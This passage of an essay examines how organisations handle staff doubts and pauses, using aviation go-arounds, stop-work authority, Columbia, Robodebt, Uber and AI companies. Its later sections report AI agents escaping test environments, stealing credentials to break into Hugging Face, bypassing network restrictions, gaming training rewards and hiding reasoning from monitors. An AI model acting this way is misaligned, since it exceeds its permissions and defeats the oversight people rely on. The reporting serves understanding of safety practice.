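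Many of the pilots who landed later regretted it, and on average they slightly agreed that they should have decided differently. Yet most described the landing as fairly normal, and few reported criticism from their company. Blajev and Curtis call this "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing bad seems to follow. An AI company could fall into the same habit, because most of the launches that raised doubts in the invented example were sound. After several went well, managers might see little reason to pause the next one.

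Going around also carries risk. Crews report a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, in about one go-around in ten. They also get little practice, since a short-haul pilot goes around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. Blajev and Curtis therefore want airlines to stop requiring go-arounds for very low-risk approaches and to train crews better for the go-arounds that are still required.

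Blajev and Curtis also recommend that airlines adopt no-fault go-around policies, set compliance targets and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. They think automatic alerts could help more than any other single measure, because an alert doesn't depend on a pilot's judgement or courage. A couple of airlines told them off the record that their compliance was close to 100 per cent. If so, low compliance elsewhere isn't inevitable, but Blajev and Curtis don't explain how those airlines achieved such a high rate.

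An AI company can't install an alert for a problem that nobody has defined. The pilots had explicit limits for speed and sink rate and still continued the approach, so a tester with only a feeling that something is wrong might be even less likely to act. On the other hand, her role is closest to that of the pilot who monitors the approach, while the people responsible for the launch most resemble the colleague flying it.

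### Stop-work authority on the job

In oil, gas and construction, stop authority is usually called stop-work authority. Sallman and Engler (2022), in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, a United Steelworkers union guide, define it as workers' right to stop unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated and removed the potential hazard. Their model is a process that a local branch of the union developed with managers at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The definition covers potential hazards, so a worker doesn't have to prove that the danger is real.

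Policies that let workers stop a job are now common in high-risk industries, but Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found few studies of what it is like to use them. During three months of fieldwork at a water utility, one of the researchers rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and watched what they did when a job went badly.

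Havinga and colleagues report that the crews stopped often, usually by handing the job to another crew, but don't give a rate. The crews found this easy when they could present it as the best way to get the work done, and they didn't regard it as a safety decision. The researchers counted every case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job as planned, so many of the stops were nothing like emergencies.

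Safety procedures were less effective: they sometimes made crews consider stopping, but seldom led them to stop. If a crew couldn't comply with a procedure, the next crew would probably have the same problem, so handing over the job seemed pointless. A tester might likewise see no point in delaying a launch by a week if nobody will use the week to write the missing test.

Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should give workers other ways to finish a job, which crews can arrange themselves. An AI company, for example, might let a tester move an update to a longer trial with volunteers without declaring it unsafe. However, workers who don't think of a stop as a safety decision are unlikely to report the reason for it, so the organisation may never learn about the hazard.

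Formal authority has some value. Havinga and colleagues cite a 2018 focus-group study by Weber and others, in which workers said they could point to the policy as their reason for stopping. But the policies can also shift blame. Companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and can then hold them responsible for not stopping if there is an accident. A tester who had signed such a pledge might feel more pressure to speak up, or might avoid looking closely at anything she wasn't sure about.

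Some managers would prefer fewer stops. In a National Academies account of a discussion about offshore safety, one speaker complained that workers who lack confidence tend to stop and call the office when they notice a problem. He wanted companies to train them well enough to handle more problems themselves. That makes sense for familiar equipment, but an unsure tester should call someone if nobody yet understands the model's behaviour.

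### Unspoken rules about speaking up

People often keep quiet at work even when no one has threatened them. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies to examine taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The first study, which drew on interviews at a large corporation, suggested that such beliefs held employees back even from suggestions meant to help the company.

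The blog From the pages (2012) lists the five beliefs that helped Detert and Edmondson explain silence. Each could affect a tester who thinks a chatbot seems off:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things. Criticising the update would therefore mean criticising the person who championed it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak. She has neither.
- Don't bypass the boss. If her manager isn't interested, she lets the matter drop.
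- Don't embarrass the boss. She won't raise the problem for the first time in a launch meeting.
- Speaking up harms your career. She expects people to remember if she was wrong.

The second belief is hardest on someone who is merely unsure. However experienced she is, an unexplained doubt won't satisfy it the way a failed test result would. It also tends to delay her until she finds evidence, and by then the launch may be over.

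People don't always stay silent out of fear. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". People learn these unwritten rules partly early in life, and can stay silent because of them even where speaking up is safe. A ban on retaliation would do little for a tester who thinks that launch meetings are for people with data. OpenAI's invitation to report anything that "feels off" directly contradicts that belief, which is a good start, but it is one sentence in a policy, and people bring long-held habits to the job.

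Edmondson is also known for her work on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as asking a naive question or admitting a mistake. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), Detert and Burris found that employees spoke up more when their managers were open to ideas, and that psychological safety helped explain this link. Part of the link may arise because managers become more open when their staff make useful suggestions.

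*A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships* proposes that teams and organisations develop shared versions of the unspoken rules, and examines how these relate to managers' openness and to silence. If this is right, a new tester learns what counts as enough evidence largely by watching what happens when other people raise doubts. Seeing a colleague get a serious answer to a vague worry could teach her more than the written policy.

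Psychological safety predicts whether people speak up. Whether they are right and whether anyone acts on what they say are separate questions. The GPT-4o testers felt able to tell OpenAI that the model was slightly off, and the company launched it anyway.

### Training people to speak up

The obvious remedy is to teach people how to raise a concern. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. The workshop covered reasons for speaking up, conversational techniques and a set formula for raising a concern, followed by role-play, according to the trial's registry entry (Mass General Brigham, *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*).

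The researchers randomly assigned 35 of the doctors to take the workshop before a simulated operation. The other 36 had an unrelated session on resuscitation before the operation and took the workshop after it. During the operation, actors and staff gave the doctors three reasons to object. The surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a colleague ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in a vein.

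The workshop made no statistically significant difference to what the doctors did in any of the three events. But the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If half of the untrained doctors had spoken up, about 80 per cent of the trained doctors would have had to do so for a trial this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement.

In discussions after the simulation, doctors most often mentioned uncertainty about the issue as an obstacle to speaking up. They also mentioned stereotypes about other team members, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and the repercussions they expected. A formula for speaking up and a second opinion were among the things that helped. The workshop supplied the formula, but a doctor can't learn from a workshop of this kind whether her worry about a particular patient is justified. A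 colleague who gives a second opinion can tell her, or at least share the uncertainty.

Other training has worked better. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020) contrasts Raemer and colleagues' result with an earlier simulation study by Pian-Smith and others, in which anaesthesiologists spoke up more after a workshop. Pian-Smith's team thought the scores should have been much higher, because participants had been told to expect opportunities to practise. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (2014) covers two studies in which the behaviour of interns and residents improved, and three in which more people felt able to speak up. Doctors in training may have more to gain from a workshop than experienced ones. They may also be more inclined to do what an instructor has just taught them, particularly in a simulation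 run by the same department.

Safety researchers know this problem from aviation, where airlines have long trained crews to challenge their captains. According to Havinga and colleagues, some of this training made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but researchers haven't shown that the wider training programmes improve safety.

Changing how a team works may do more to help people speak up than asking them to be braver. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (2026), surgical teams introduced a structured briefing during operations. Afterwards, scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses found it significantly easier to speak up. Surgical residents, who already found it easy, stayed at about the same level. Average scores were between 5.8 and 6.3 out of 7 throughout, which left little room for improvement.

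The result concerns how easy people found it to speak, rather than how often they did. The study also had no comparison group, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. But the briefing addressed the main obstacle in Raemer and colleagues' trial more directly than a workshop could. A nurse who knows what the surgeon is planning can better tell whether something unexpected is happening. AI testers could similarly benefit from hearing what engineers changed in an update and what worries those engineers.

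Anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, which is when a warning might matter most. A launch team could have the same problem in the few days before a deadline.

### Graded phrases, invitations and required answers

Many hospitals teach staff to raise a concern in three steps: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "This is a safety issue". The first two phrases suit someone without proof because they describe the speaker's state of mind, which needs no supporting data. Each step is also harder for colleagues to dismiss as small talk. The third phrase may be too strong for someone who still isn't sure, so an AI company could replace it with "I can't tell whether this is safe, and I think we should wait until someone can."

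Blajev and Curtis recommend a similar escalation in the cockpit. If an approach is unstable at 500 feet, the monitoring pilot should say "unstable" and repeat it every 100 feet until the flying pilot corrects the problem or the aircraft reaches a critical point. At that point the call changes to "go around". Both pilots know in advance when the call will change from a description to an instruction. The three hospital phrases have no such point unless the hospital adds one, so a doctor could hear all three and carry on.

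Scripts like these leave most of the work of speaking up to the junior person. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises simulation research for focusing on making subordinates more courageous, when leaders also contribute to silence. In its 13 simulations with 39 participants, an obstetrician working with the researchers deliberately made errors of judgement or behaved unprofessionally at five set moments. In later interviews, twelve faculty members discussed what makes a leader approachable. The study did not measure whether more people would speak up if leaders changed their behaviour.

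A leader can help by explicitly asking for doubts. "Does anyone have any concerns?" lets everyone stay silent, and a busy leader will probably take the silence as agreement. "What was the oddest thing you noticed this week?" implies that there is something to report, and people can answer it without having to prove that it matters.

A stronger version requires an answer from each person. Blajev and Curtis distinguish passive calls, which a pilot makes only when something is wrong, from active calls, made on every approach. If nobody makes a passive call, the approach may be fine, or the monitoring pilot may have missed the problem or been afraid to mention it. A missing active call always means something is wrong. They want the pilot who isn't responsible for the decision to make these calls, and to state facts rather than opinions, so that a junior pilot can make them without seeming to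 challenge the captain.

A tester could likewise be required to write down her greatest doubt about every update, or state that she has none. She would no longer have to decide whether a vague feeling justified interrupting anyone. Colleagues should answer separately before they discuss the update, because otherwise the first person to write "no concerns" may influence the rest. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also answered separately before their discussion.

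Required answers can become routine. Pilots who landed from unstable approaches were less likely to complete all their standard calls, so requiring people to speak doesn't ensure that they will. People may also learn to write "no concerns" because anything else leads to a meeting. The company could check for this by occasionally giving testers a version with a known fault and counting how many mention it.

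The oil-industry paper *Safe To Start* considers expanding "stop work" authority into authority to "start work safely", which would apply to every function in an organisation and let people clarify arrangements before a job begins. For an AI launch, this would mean holding the update by default until the testers agree that their questions have been answered. Testers with doubts wouldn't have to interrupt a launch already under way, but a single stubborn tester would have more power to delay one. The paper proposes the idea as something to investigate and doesn't establish that the change reduces accidents.

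### What AI company staff know about their channels

In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four AI companies said their policies explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, rather than requiring certainty.

Staff may not know that they are allowed to pause. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) reports, based on interviews, that many current and former employees of leading developers didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing organisation may trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

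The more recent *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in ordinary meetings, where most doubts would first come up. They stayed silent because they feared damage to their reputations. This resembles the unspoken rule about career consequences more than a fear of being fired. An anonymous hotline wouldn't solve the problem, because a tester can't take part anonymously in a meeting about her own results.

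People who use AI at work may have similar difficulties. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* cites a warning that pressure to embrace AI could discourage employees from speaking up, for fear of seeming resistant to innovation. In the same research, more than a third of executives weren't confident that they could quickly shut down AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An employee who doubts an agent can't get it paused quickly if nobody knows how to stop it.

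The earlier interviews with software engineers and anti-trafficking practitioners support the view that knowing about a problem is often not enough. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* also supports this view and identifies workplace culture as the cause. None of this research measures how often staff at leading AI companies had a doubt and kept quiet.

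AIWI is trying to fill part of the gap with an anonymous survey developed with Coventry University. According to AIWI, employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. They cover awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking about details only someone in the industry would know. It has promised a report.

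The results will need careful interpretation. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. Suppose 30 per cent of staff distrust their internal channels, and 30 per cent of them respond, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Distrust would then appear in 56 per cent of the responses, nearly twice the true figure. The survey could also understate distrust if people who distrust their employer are afraid to respond.

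Companies could survey their own staff more easily than AIWI can, and would probably get a higher response rate, but employees who distrust the company might not answer honestly. An independent organisation could run the survey with the company's cooperation and give managers only the overall results.

### Conditions that make a pause likely

Managers can easily overestimate how often people stop when they should. Blajev and Curtis also surveyed 128 airline managers, most of whom couldn't say how often their own crews complied with the go-around policy. Those who estimated compliance across the industry put it at about 20 per cent on average, when the true figure was about 3 per cent. Estimates for their own airlines averaged 34 per cent. The 14 managers whose figures from flight data looked realistic were more worried about the problem than the others, but the group was too small to show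 whether the data caused the worry.

An AI company could make the same mistake if it counted only the doubts it received. A year without a pause might mean that every launch was sound or that nobody dared to object. AIWI recommends that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how satisfied people are with the process. Companies would also learn a lot by asking, after each faulty launch, who had noticed something beforehand and what they did about it. The answers would be useful only if people could admit without punishment that they had stayed silent, which is why Blajev and Curtis want airlines to follow up unstable landings without blame.

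No study has compared all the remedies, so any ranking is partly a judgement. A second person who takes the doubt seriously looks most promising, because pilots who abandoned a landing often recalled being prompted and doctors said a second opinion helped. A useful way to spend the pause probably ranks second. The water crews stopped readily when another crew could take over, and Toyota's workers know that a team leader will arrive within seconds. Briefings and required answers have weaker evidence, but they need few resources and don't depend on the doubter's courage. A short course in speaking up is a poor substitute for any of these measures.

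People also have to agree beforehand on which concerns will pause a launch. At OpenAI, the remark that GPT-4o felt "slightly off" had no fixed consequence, so the people who wanted to launch could decide at the time how much weight to give it. A company could instead agree to delay a launch for a day while someone investigates if two testers independently report the same unexplained change. Neither tester would then have to demand a pause or be certain that she was right.

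## What happens to doubts when acting on them is expensive?

A rule that two testers' doubts delay a launch by a day is harder to keep when the delay would disappoint investors or wipe out a government's forecast savings than when it costs little. The more a pause costs, the more likely a fault has to be before a review is worthwhile, so an organisation can reasonably want stronger evidence before an expensive pause. But the expense can also lead the organisation to avoid looking for that evidence.

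### Columbia and the missing photographs

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Sixteen days earlier, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. They could show that the foam was large and could show roughly where it had hit, but not how much damage it had done. They had tested their computer model only on pieces hundreds of times smaller.

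The engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three separate requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort after asking who needed the images and finding no formal requirement for them. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but didn't send it because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command.

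The Board concluded that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have had to show that it was safe. They had to do this without the photographs that might have proved it. NASA was trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the Board thought this deadline might already have begun to influence how managers dealt with foam.

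Taking photographs would have been far less trouble than most pauses. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing the crew was 10,000 times as bad as the trouble of getting the images, and that the images would have led to a successful rescue one time in ten. The images were then worth getting, by the formula used for launches, if the chance of fatal damage was above 0.1 per cent. The Board judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight.

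### NASA's rules for formal dissent

The Board recommended a technical authority that did not depend on the shuttle programme for money and had no responsibility for its schedule. NASA set up such authorities and wrote a procedure for dissent into its programme management rules, known as NPR 7120.5. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review, which works roughly like this:

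1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
2. They present the disagreement together to the next level of management.
3. The manager records the decision, gives it to the dissenter and adds it to the programme's records.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the level above, and ultimately to NASA's Administrator.

Under these rules, Rocha could have appealed above his managers without breaking the chain of command, because the appeal is part of the chain. The joint statement also helps preserve an objection's detail as it moves up. But NASA expects a dissenter to give a sound rationale, so an engineer with an unexplained feeling would still need help turning it into an argument. AIWI found no comparable right of appeal at OpenAI.

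### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used automated data-matching to claim money back from people on benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

This method produces false debts for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. Unless she could produce payslips or bank records, sometimes from years earlier, she could receive a bill.

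The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income was inconsistent with social security law, which assesses income fortnight by fortnight. The proposal that reached cabinet in 2015 did not properly warn ministers of this. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme to comply. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

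Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, could see how income averaging affected individual people. Before the scheme, staff like her had checked figures with employers. In early 2017, she wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, and described the errors she was finding in the files. The government kept relying on income averaging for more than two years. It stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that debts calculated this way had no legal basis and while a case was before the Federal Court. In 2021, that court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

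The Robodebt lawyers had more than professional uncertainty, because they could point to the text of the law, and they were right. Their experience shows that people with better evidence do not always get a better hearing. Officials had promised savings of more than A$1 billion. Finalising a legal opinion would have cost very little by comparison, but its conclusion might have ended the scheme. An organisation in that position may avoid even a cheap check because it can guess the result.

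The burden of proof was on the wrong people. Benefit recipients had to show that they owed nothing, and staff had to persuade their superiors that the scheme was unlawful, while for years nobody made the departments show that it was lawful.

### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed executives and lawyers about the safety of the test fleet. According to Efrati's report in The Information (December 2018), Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that some of the operators did not seem properly trained, and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles."

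The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in to limit false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone.

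The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and attributed these to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Some months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

Miller had been right about the operators. But he could not have shown that a car was about to fail to recognise a pedestrian, and the crash record was ambiguous. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. An executive could have found those figures fairly reassuring. The people running the test programme were responsible for deciding what to do, and Arizona did not require them to show that the cars were safe before using public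 roads.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The person with the least say over staffing and software bore the criminal responsibility, although she was the only one who could have braked. Uber put a second operator back in the cars when it resumed testing, and later sold the unit to Aurora, the company with the grounding policy.

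### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, Forlini reports, and he and Mikita Balesni worked on the company's own investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed all three.

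OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a "thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive material. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the violations.

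The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, and never in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He said that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

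In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, to a news site. They worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They also wrote that the way the company had talked about the dismissals was making colleagues afraid to speak up.

Outsiders were already asking about the subjects that concerned the researchers. In questions to OpenAI dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why METR and another group, Redwood Research, had received data for only a limited period, and how the company had assessed whether technical changes to Astra would make the model harder to oversee. These questions don't show why the researchers lost their jobs.

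Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited the handling of information as its reason. Beyond that, the public has only OpenAI's account of its own investigation and the researchers' account of what they heard in meetings. Either could be accurate. The three could also have broken a rule while raising awkward concerns, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly because of those concerns. A court hearing a retaliation claim could demand the documents.

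OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for leaving out the details, but without those details, a tester who reads the company's statement can't tell which conduct would be safe. She might decide not to talk to an outside evaluator even when that is part of her job.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also stopped expensive work several times. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it tested safeguards at a smaller scale. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as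 much computing power as the models it monitored.

The caution was partly due to a doubt about Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which its own rules require the strongest safeguards. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. During the tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. By then, OpenAI had restarted the large training run (on 28 August) and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

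OpenAI treated the possibility of danger as a reason for precautions and then looked for proof, the reverse of what happened with Columbia. However, the doubt came with strong test results, and the company had defined that category of danger in advance.

OpenAI's second training pause began on 25 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) describes an incident five days earlier in which an agent given a search task bypassed network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that the company had disclosed other incidents involving government websites hours before the pause, and that it expected to have to "hit pause"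 again.

Training resumed about four weeks later with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences, which exposed faults that it could then fix. The results listed in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

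In August, OpenAI also introduced a rule about the burden of proof. When its monitoring system flags that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, or OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An automated alert leads to a pause by default, while a tester's doubt leads to a review, for which the company's written policy sets no time limit. There are sensible reasons for the difference, since an agent can do damage in minutes and the system flags a defined kind of event. But a tester who says that a model seems wrong might reasonably ask for a response deadline too.

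By the company's account, all of these pauses followed incidents or measured results, and none began with someone who had only a feeling. Outsiders also have to take much of the explanation on trust. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some commenters suspected the August pause was marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that was going badly. 刘 also reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. That pressure makes the pause more impressive if the company's account is true, but the same pressure could shorten the next one.

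### Anthropic's changed commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections under that policy instead of waiting for a definite answer.

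Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0. TIME reported that month that the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

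The change shifts the burden of proof. Under the 2023 promise, a member of staff could argue for stopping because the company had not shown its safeguards to be adequate. That is no longer enough under the conditions TIME describes, because executives must reach two conclusions before stopping. One is about rival companies, and a safety tester would have little to contribute to it.

Anthropic could answer that a promise protects no one if nobody expects the company to keep it, and that it still publishes risk reports and invites staff to criticise them. It has also continued to delay some work. According to 北京商报, it paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its models broke out of test environments. In November, a spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow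 for more security.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

That statement responded to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article published on 24 November. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

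The employees gave fairly specific reasons. Models were getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would eventually trick them. Staff with direct knowledge of the risks also feared that executives would put profits first, and several felt that their leaders no longer grasped how serious the problem was.

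OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The point about internal models matters because one proposal was to reserve the strongest models for the companies' own use. Using a model internally is still a deployment, and fewer outsiders can see what goes wrong.

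The article doesn't show what share of several thousand employees agrees with its two dozen sources, though that is a lot of sources for a news story. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the article suggests that staff at both companies were willing to voice doubts, at least in private, and that these doubts had not led to agreement on what would justify stopping. "May slow down" describes an intention, and neither company said in the article who could make it slow down.

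### Why cheap checks don't happen

An organisation that can't afford a long pause can usually still investigate whether it needs one. In the older cases, investigating the doubt would have cost much less than stopping altogether. NASA could have asked for photographs, Australian officials could have had a legal opinion finished, and Uber could have put the second operator back while it looked into the damage reports. OpenAI could likewise have waited a few days before launching the GPT-4o update.

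The person who orders a check may also have to deal with the result. If the checks had confirmed the doubts, Ham would have had a damaged shuttle in orbit and a badly disrupted schedule, and officials would have had to explain to ministers why the promised savings were unlawful. Independence helps because someone without a deadline can order the check, but that person also needs some power. The Australian tribunal was independent and reached the right answer, but its decision settled only one person's case and the scheme kept running.

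It also makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever can get the evidence most easily. A debris engineer couldn't order a satellite photograph, and a benefit recipient might not have a payslip from five years ago. NASA could have obtained the photograph, and the Australian government could have obtained the payslip. The same argument applies to a tester who lacks access to the training data.

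Commercial pressure is the hardest influence to isolate. Robodebt was a government scheme and NASA had no shareholders, but Robodebt's forecast savings and NASA's construction deadline created much the same pressure as a product launch. Most projects that turn out well also have deadlines. Showing that pressure caused the bad decisions would require comparable cases in which managers had the same doubts but less to lose.

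### Doubts that came to nothing

Apart from the recent ones, the cases above are famous because something terrible happened. Investigators then read the emails and found that somebody had given a warning. In the invented example of 100 launches, nearly four in five doubts were mistaken, but if only faulty launches led to inquiries, every doubt in the public record would look justified.

A fairer test would include doubts that organisations overruled without disaster and pauses they agreed to. NASA provides an example of each. In June 2006, its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the tank that might shed foam. NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them but overruled them, partly because a delay would have put more pressure on later flights. The two did not appeal because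 the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

In February 2009, NASA managers made the opposite choice and postponed a shuttle launch by about a month. A valve had broken on the previous flight, and engineers couldn't yet say whether a fragment might puncture a fuel line. They used the delay to test the effect of fragments and develop a better way to inspect valves for cracks. The postponed flight was also safe, though nobody knows whether it would have been equally safe in February.

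At least one pause in releasing an AI model looks excessive in hindsight. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the risk, but the immediate danger seems to have been smaller than OpenAI feared.

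| | Serious fault or harm came to light | None came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation went ahead | Columbia, Robodebt, Uber's test cars, the GPT-4o update | Discovery in July 2006 |
| The organisation waited | OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 | Discovery in March 2009, GPT-2 |

The number of cases in each box doesn't indicate how common that outcome is, because nobody drew these cases at random from all the doubts professionals have raised. The right-hand column is short mainly because uneventful launches and unnecessary delays attract few investigators. The table does show that each outcome occurs, so an organisation can't infer from Columbia that it should always wait, or from Discovery in 2006 that its experts worry too much.

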